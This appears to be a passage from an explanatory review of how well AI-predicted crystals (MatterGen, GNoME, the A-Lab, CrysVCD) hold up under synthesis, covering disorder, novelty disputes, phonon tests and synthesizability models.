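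The three failures were Cr₂MoO₆, Mn₃NiO₆ and LaMoO₄. Chemists had already made Cr₂MoO₆ at high pressure in the 1970s, but it was missing from the team's reference data and so counted as new. An attempt at Mn₃NiO₆ produced a different, known oxide of manganese and nickel. The referee called that result reasonable, because nickel is stable with a valence of +2 at high temperature and the formula requires +3. The attempts at LaMoO₄ did not produce the intended crystal.

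### Was it a new compound?

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the sample was a version of Ta₁⸝₂Cr₁⸝₂O₂, a compound known since 1971. It contains equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, scattered at random over the same sites. The MatterGen team reported that its sample was disordered too, with the metals sharing sites instead of following the regular pattern MatterGen had generated. When one structure is rotated by 90°, the atoms in the two compounds occupy the same positions within measurement error.

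MatterGen's training data contained at least three ordered versions of the known compound, listed as TaCrO₄. The disordered compound itself was in the reference set for checking novelty, although Juelsholt's abstract places it in the training data. The novelty check missed the match because it compares an ordered crystal with a disordered one only if the proportions of each element agree to within 10%. Tantalum makes up a third of the metal atoms in TaCr₂O₆ but half in the known compound.

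The sample may not have had the intended composition either. Juelsholt refitted the team's X-ray data and obtained Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂, with 10% chromium oxide as an impurity, compared with the 2% the team had found. The original fit assumed that the atoms don't vibrate, which is impossible and distorts the estimated proportions. The new fit matches the data better, but it needs a correction for an instrument whose details are unknown, and Juelsholt recommends measuring the sample again.

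If the refit is right, the composition is closer to the known compound than to the prediction. Ordinary valences may explain why. The charges in TaCrO₄ balance with Ta⁵⁺ and Cr³⁺ alone, while TaCr₂O₆ needs half its chromium to be the less common Cr⁴⁺. The refitted composition would need only about a quarter of its chromium to be Cr⁴⁺.

Juelsholt's argument about stiffness is weaker. He says a good model should have proposed the known compound instead, because its bulk modulus is 181 GPa and the new sample's is 169 GPa. But the team had asked for 200 GPa, not for the stiffest oxide of these metals, and had deliberately filtered out known materials.

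Whether the compound is new depends partly on the definition of "new". Nobody had reported the exact ratio in TaCr₂O₆ before, but chemists already knew that tantalum and chromium can mix over a wide range in this structure. That range contains endless possible ratios, so counting each as a discovery would make discoveries very easy. Juelsholt did not contact the MatterGen team before publishing, so the paper includes no response from them. The paper reports finding no other known compounds among MatterGen's published crystals, apart from some iron-based oxides that the MatterGen team had already identified as probably disordered.

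### Why disorder is hard for crystal generators

In an ordered crystal, every site holds one particular element, while in a disordered crystal, different elements share a site, so one copy of the cell may have tantalum where the next has chromium. MatterGen, like CrysVCD, can generate only ordered crystals, because both place a whole atom at every position.

A single disordered material can therefore appear as many different ordered crystals, each of which may count as new. The MatterGen team wrote a matching program to detect this after a referee criticised their original definition of novelty. The program treats two elements as able to swap places if their electronegativities (how strongly they attract electrons) differ by at most 1 and their atomic radii by less than 30%. With this check, MatterGen's share of stable, unique and new crystals fell from 44% to 39%, and the number found in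 a search for magnets fell from 248 to 59. Even then, eight of the ten randomly chosen crystals that the team inspected from this search were versions of a well-known iron-cobalt alloy.

Disorder also affects stability. At high temperature, a random mixture gains an advantage from the number of ways its atoms can be arranged. If a fraction x of the sites holds one element and the rest hold another, perfectly random mixing lowers the free energy per site by

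−kT · [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)],

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. For TaCr₂O₆, x is ⅓. At 1,500 °C, the temperature of the final heating, the formula gives 0.097 eV per metal site, or 0.032 eV per atom. The ordered crystal's energy above hull is only 0.024 eV per atom, so mixing can matter as much as the quantity that the stability test measures. A random arrangement usually costs some energy compared with the best ordered one, which offsets part of the gain.

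Jakob (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, lists disorder as one reason many materials on the computed hull are hard to make while some above it occur naturally. A charge rule doesn't help with disorder, because swapping two atoms leaves the total charge unchanged.

CrysVCD is especially prone to this problem because more than half of its training compounds are alloys, in which elements often share sites. Its limit on cell size makes the problem worse. The simplest ordered cell close to Juelsholt's composition has 21 atoms (three tantalum, four chromium and 14 oxygen), while the crystals in MP-20 have at most 20.

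The matching program's test for similar elements can also give a first indication of whether CrysVCD's two highlighted candidates, GeC and CoSnO₂, might be disordered. Germanium and carbon differ too much in size to pass the test, so GeC is unlikely to be disordered in this way. Cobalt and tin pass, but the test is loose and Sn²⁺ ions are much larger than Co²⁺ ions, so they may not mix in practice. Anyone trying to make CoSnO₂ should still check whether the two metals share sites, because the predicted dielectric constant applies only to the ordered crystal.

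## GNoME and the A-Lab, from predicted crystals to made ones

The MatterGen team tried to make four crystals. Two papers that Nature published together on 29 November 2023 reported work on a much larger scale. One introduced GNoME (graph networks for materials exploration), a Google DeepMind system that predicted hundreds of thousands of stable crystals. The other introduced the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that tried to make 58 predicted compounds. GNoME remains the clearest case of proposing crystals first and screening them afterwards, the approach CrysVCD is meant to improve on.

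### How GNoME searched

In GNoME, conventional programs proposed the candidates, and neural networks chose which to check with DFT. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes two routes.

In the first route, a program took a known crystal and swapped some of its elements for others that tend to replace them. It could also swap only some atoms of an element, which can turn an ordinary perovskite, A₂B₂X₆, into a double perovskite, A₂BB′X₆. These swaps produced more than a billion candidates. New atoms rarely fit the old cell exactly, so the networks predicted each candidate's energy at 20 cell volumes, from 80% to 120% of the original, and kept the lowest value.

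The second route began with a formula alone. A network predicted whether the formula was likely to be stable. If so, a program generated 100 random arrangements of its atoms and relaxed them with DFT. CrysVCD also goes from formula to structure, but it uses a diffusion model instead of a random search.

The team added the DFT results to the training data, retrained the networks and repeated the cycle six times. The typical error in predicted energy fell from 0.021 to 0.011 eV per atom. The share of DFT-checked candidates that turned out stable rose from under 6% to over 80% on the first route, and from under 3% to 33% on the second, which made 100 attempts per formula. CrysVCD's fine-tuning resembles a single round of this cycle.

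Unlike CrysVCD's team, the GNoME team found the charge-balance rule too strict because it excludes real compounds such as Li₁₅Si₄, whose charges add up to −1 if lithium is +1 and silicon is −4. They relaxed the rule for formulas and eventually dropped it for partial swaps, which then contributed to about 61% of the stable crystals they found.

### Predicted, stable and made

| Crystals | What the number counts |
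|---|---|
| 2.2 million | Structures below the hull as it stood before GNoME |
| 381,000 | New structures on the hull after it was updated |
| 736 | Structures that match crystals other laboratories made independently |

The first number is much larger than the second because the new crystals also compete with one another. GNoME's crystals displaced at least 5,000 older entries from the hull too, and Merchant and colleagues expect later discoveries to displace GNoME's crystals in the same way.

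The 736 matches are good evidence that some predictions were right. GNoME started from database snapshots taken in 2021, and Google DeepMind (2023) said in its announcement that outside researchers had created these structures in concurrent work. The matches amount to 0.2% of the 381,000 predicted crystals, but hardly anyone had tried to make the others, so this percentage isn't a success rate, and the matches can't show how many attempts would fail.

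### What chemists objected to

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, asked whether GNoME's crystals were credible, new and useful. The two chemists read the first 250 entries in a public archive of about 2,000, then examined ten random entries from the full list of 384,870. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three criteria.

TbSmF₃₀ is their clearest example of an implausible compound. Terbium and samarium are both normally +3, so 30 fluorines at −1 leave a total charge of −24. Much of the surplus fluorine forms F₂ molecules in the predicted crystal, the same fault as in MatterGen's KCl₈. A charge check would have removed the compound, so relaxing the rule had a drawback as well as a benefit.

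Their main objection to novelty is that a predicted crystal can be ordered where a real one would not be. In the predicted TbSmSeO₂, terbium and samarium occupy separate sites, but the two ions have the same charge and nearly the same size. In a real sample they would almost certainly mix, giving a close relative of the known compound La₂SeO₂. All ten of the random entries matched structures already on record.

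Symmetry statistics suggest that the problem occurs throughout the list. Separating similar atoms onto different sites usually lowers a crystal's symmetry. The four most common space groups in GNoME's list, which cover about a third of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Only one of the 24 most common space groups in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main database of experimental structures, lacks one.

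About 42,000 of GNoME's entries (11%) are of doubtful use because they contain radioactive promethium, actinium, protactinium, technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Actinium is also scarce, and a tonne of uranium yields less than a milligram of it. Cheetham and Seshadri also argue that a compound becomes a material only when it shows some function, so GNoME's list of proposed compounds contained no new materials.

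The critics still considered the underlying approach sound, because its overall compositions were credible. Merchant and colleagues had already answered part of the criticism by naming disorder, vibrations and synthesis as open problems in their paper. Their count of 45,500 new structure types is still in doubt, since treating a disordered crystal as ordered can make a familiar structure look new.

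### A laboratory run by robots

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, chose targets that lay within 0.01 eV per atom of the Materials Project's hull, checked them against DeepMind's data, and kept only those that should survive in air. The A-Lab then worked through each target:

1. A model trained on published syntheses suggested up to five recipes, and a second model chose the temperature.
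2. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and ground up the product.
3. An X-ray instrument measured the product, and software estimated which compounds it contained.
4. If the target made up less than half of the sample, another program proposed a new recipe.

The program in the last step avoids intermediate compounds that leave too little energy for the final reaction. One route to CaFe₂P₂O₉ passed through two stable phosphates, and turning them into the target would release only 0.008 eV per atom. A different route left 0.077 eV per atom for the final reaction and raised the yield by about 70%.

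The original paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The corrected version gives 36 from 57, or 63%. Only 30% of the 353 individual recipes produced their target.

### Were the products new?

X-rays scattered by a crystal form a pattern of peaks that depends on the type and spacing of its atoms. To identify a sample, researchers adjust a model of its structure until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. If two metals alternate in a regular order, the arrangement of atoms repeats over a longer distance, which often adds peaks to the X-ray pattern. Those peaks are missing if the metals mix at random.

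Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the A-Lab's patterns and concluded that it had made no new materials. They found problems with 35 of the 36 products that they counted as claimed full successes, and some products had more than one:

| Problem | Products affected |
|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
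| A very poor fit to the X-ray data | 18 |
| A fit to a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| A correctly identified compound that was already known | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄ shows how they reasoned. The predicted crystal has magnesium and nickel in a regular order, which should produce an extra peak, but the sample had none. The size of the sample's cell also fits a random mixture. Magnesium oxide's cell is 4.214 ångströms wide and nickel oxide's is 4.172, so a mixture with one nickel for every three magnesiums should measure about 4.203, which matches the sample. Chemists have studied such mixtures for many years. Five other products were probably disordered lead antimony oxides already reported in the 1980s.

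Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, told Chemistry World (2024) that the software had analysed the patterns at a "complete novice human level". Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab, had already posted extra data that he argued confirmed the syntheses. He agreed that a person could analyse the patterns better but wrote that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

In 2026 Nature published an *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues. According to the correction, "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The team removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They reanalysed the other 40 by hand, confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive. Referees reviewed this work.

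Much of the dispute is about what counts as success. The A-Lab team counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues say such a version is usually a known compound, and both can be right about the same sample. The corrected result shows that robots can make many air-stable oxides and phosphates from recipes based on the literature, but it is not evidence that computed stability leads to new compounds.

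### Why a stable crystal may not form

Nearly all of the 17 targets that the A-Lab failed to make were on the computed hull. Eleven had a reaction step that released less than 0.05 eV per atom, so the reaction was too slow for a four-hour heating. The researchers later made two more targets by regrinding some of these samples and heating them to higher temperatures, so a slow reaction can keep a crystal from forming even when it is possible to make.

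Other targets failed because of the ingredients or the product's form. The phosphate used to make CaCr₂P₂O₉ evaporates above 450 °C, which changed the proportions of the mixture. Mo(PO₃)₅ melted and became a glass, whose atoms have no regular pattern. The energy and phonon tests don't cover how a crystal forms, so they could not have predicted these problems.

Sometimes the hull is wrong. Attempts to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ gave LaMnO₃, a common compound that DFT places 0.12 eV per atom above the hull. With a more accurate energy for LaMnO₃, the target would no longer count as stable. Within the narrow range of energies above the hull that the A-Lab tested, a lower value didn't clearly make success more likely.

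### Thirty-four compounds in an arc furnace

In November 2026, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues reported a stricter test in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They tried to make 34 three-element compounds on or near the hulls of major databases by melting the ingredients together in an electric arc, then examined the products with X-rays. They didn't count a disordered version of the target as a success.

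| Result | Targets |
|---|---|
| A predicted lowest-energy structure | 6 |
| Another ordered structure with the same formula | 2 |
| A disordered version or another solid solution | 11 |
| A mixture of other compounds | 11 |
| Products that the team couldn't identify | 4 |

Chemists had already reported three of the eight that formed. Three others, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were new. The disordered group may include a few successes that went unrecognized. Iron and cobalt, for instance, differ by only one electron, so X-rays barely reveal whether their atoms are in order.

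One target, Hf₂MoIr, was still disordered after a week at 1,000 °C, with its molybdenum and iridium atoms mixed at random. The ordered form might be stable only at lower temperatures, where the atoms move too slowly to form it. TaCr₂O₆, MatterGen's one reported success, was also disordered.

The databases also conflict. Of the 31 targets that appear in more than one database, 14 lie below the hull in one and above it in another.

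The team ran phonon tests with MatterSim, so their results are directly relevant to CrysVCD. For eight targets, every structure below the hull was phonon-unstable, and none of the eight formed. Excluding these targets would have raised the success rate from 8 in 34 (24%) to 8 in 26 (31%). Phonon stability is worth testing, but most of the remaining compounds still failed.

Adding a disorder prediction helped much more. Eleven targets were phonon-stable, lay below the hull in the Open Quantum Materials Database, and had less than a 20% chance of disorder according to Jakob's model. Eight of those (73%) formed, and none of the other 23 did. That rate is probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose these criteria after seeing the results. The disorder model was also trained on reported compounds, which could include the three known ones.

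Chemical knowledge may help too. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a search by Gautier and colleagues, in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed. All the targets had three elements in equal amounts and 18 valence electrons per formula, a count that often gives stable compounds. The result is encouraging for CrysVCD's general idea of starting from an electron rule. But Gautier's group also chose targets far below the hull. The six that came out as a single phase were at least 0.13 eV per atom below it, so the electron count isn't the only reason they formed.

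### Predicting whether a crystal can be made

Several models from 2025 and 2026 try to predict directly whether a crystal can be made, a property called synthesizability. An ordinary classifier would need examples of crystals that chemists can and can't make, but databases rarely record failed attempts, as *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) points out.

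Most models therefore use positive-unlabelled learning. Reported crystals are the positive examples, and hypothetical ones stay unlabelled because some may be possible to make. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (2026) describes one version. In each round, a program treats a different part of the unlabelled set as negative, trains a classifier and scores the rest. It then combines the results of many rounds into a final label for each material.

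*Learning the Chronology of Materials Discovery for Synthesizability Prediction* (Park and Walsh, 2026) introduced ChronoSyn, a model that also learns the order in which chemists reported known compounds. It recognised 52.4% of the reported formulas in a test set from the Materials Project, compared with 47.0% for the same model without dates. Shuffling the dates removed most of the gain, so the order of discovery is informative.

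However, the score depends heavily on the unlabelled examples. When Park and Walsh added hypothetical formulas from a second database, ChronoSyn's score rose to 87.3%, so a high score in one paper may reflect an easier test. Both figures also assume a base rate of 8.1%, which nobody can measure directly.

More than half of the copper oxides with lanthanides in ChronoSyn's data date from 1987 to 1996, when physicists were racing to find new superconductors. A model that learns such patterns partly predicts what chemists will choose to study. This can help in planning experiments, but it differs from predicting whether a compound can exist.

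How researchers split their data also matters. *Compiling Chemical Knowledge into Executable Descriptors for Materials Prediction* (2026) uses 100,194 structures and holds out 10% of the reported and unlabelled groups for testing, so a test crystal may have close relatives in the training set. Park and Walsh set a harder task, closer to real discovery, by training only on compounds reported up to 2015, 2018 or 2020 and testing on later ones.

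ChronoSyn also uses only the formula, so it gives diamond and graphite the same score. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) tests for this weakness with pairs of MP-20 structures that share a formula, one reported and the other only computed. A model can tell the two apart only by using the structure. But the computed structure may be one that nobody has tried to make.

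Prein and colleagues ran into both kinds of error when they chose compounds to make in their laboratory. Most of their early candidates were unrealistic structures of well-known compounds. A structure-based model removed these but favoured unrealistic chemistry, so the team combined it with a composition-based model. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, six of the seven compounds that Prein's team made had already been reported.

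These models can help a laboratory decide what to try first. None yet gives a probability that CrysVCD's users could accept as stated, because that would require records of many fair attempts that failed.

### Automated laboratories in late 2026

Automated laboratories have made the most convincing progress in improving known types of material. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review from November, describes Rainbow, a system with four robotic modules. Rainbow ran 3,648 syntheses of perovskite nanocrystals, which are tiny light-emitting particles, and tuned their brightness and colour purity at six target colours. The instruments could measure the results directly from the light.

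Finding a new compound is harder to automate because someone has to show that the product isn't already known. In the review, the A-Lab counts as evidence of automated synthesis guided by X-ray measurements, but the correction limits the lab's claims of novelty.

Later software from Di Gianluca and colleagues compared every X-ray pattern with known compounds and with a disordered version of each ordered structure, a possibility that Leeman and colleagues had said the A-Lab neglected. Anthropic's Claude models helped write the code, ran the fits when instructed and searched the literature. The researchers made all the final decisions about which structure had formed.

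A database search alone isn't enough to establish novelty. The Materials Project labels YSnCu, one of the team's targets, "theoretical", although the ICSD contains it. Only a more thorough literature search showed the team that YSnCu and two other products were already known. Anyone who makes CoSnO₂, CrysVCD's dielectric candidate, would need to search the literature as thoroughly, since its absence from the Materials Project doesn't prove that it is new.

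### CrysVCD and the real world

The MIT News release gives only computational evidence and reports no synthesis of any CrysVCD crystal, although its headline refers to materials "that work in the real world". The same group's SCIGEN project led to two compounds that were made in the laboratory, but their compositions differed from the predicted ones.

According to the release, unstable designs are also one reason so few new AI-designed materials have reached products. That is reasonable, but designing materials with better calculated stability would solve only part of the problem. The compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues tried were on or close to the hull, and about three quarters failed. CrysVCD's threshold of 0.1 eV per atom admits crystals much further from the hull, including some that would be harder to make.

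CrysVCD's charge rule would have been little help with those 34 compounds, because most of them consist largely of metals and the rule doesn't filter alloys. The fine-tuning for phonon stability is more promising, because the phonon test ruled out eight failures and no successes.

A disorder check would be easy to add. Jakob's model takes only a formula as input, so CrysVCD could run it right after the charge filter, before DiffCSP places the atoms. The team could then try to make a random sample of the crystals that pass every test and report both successes and failures.
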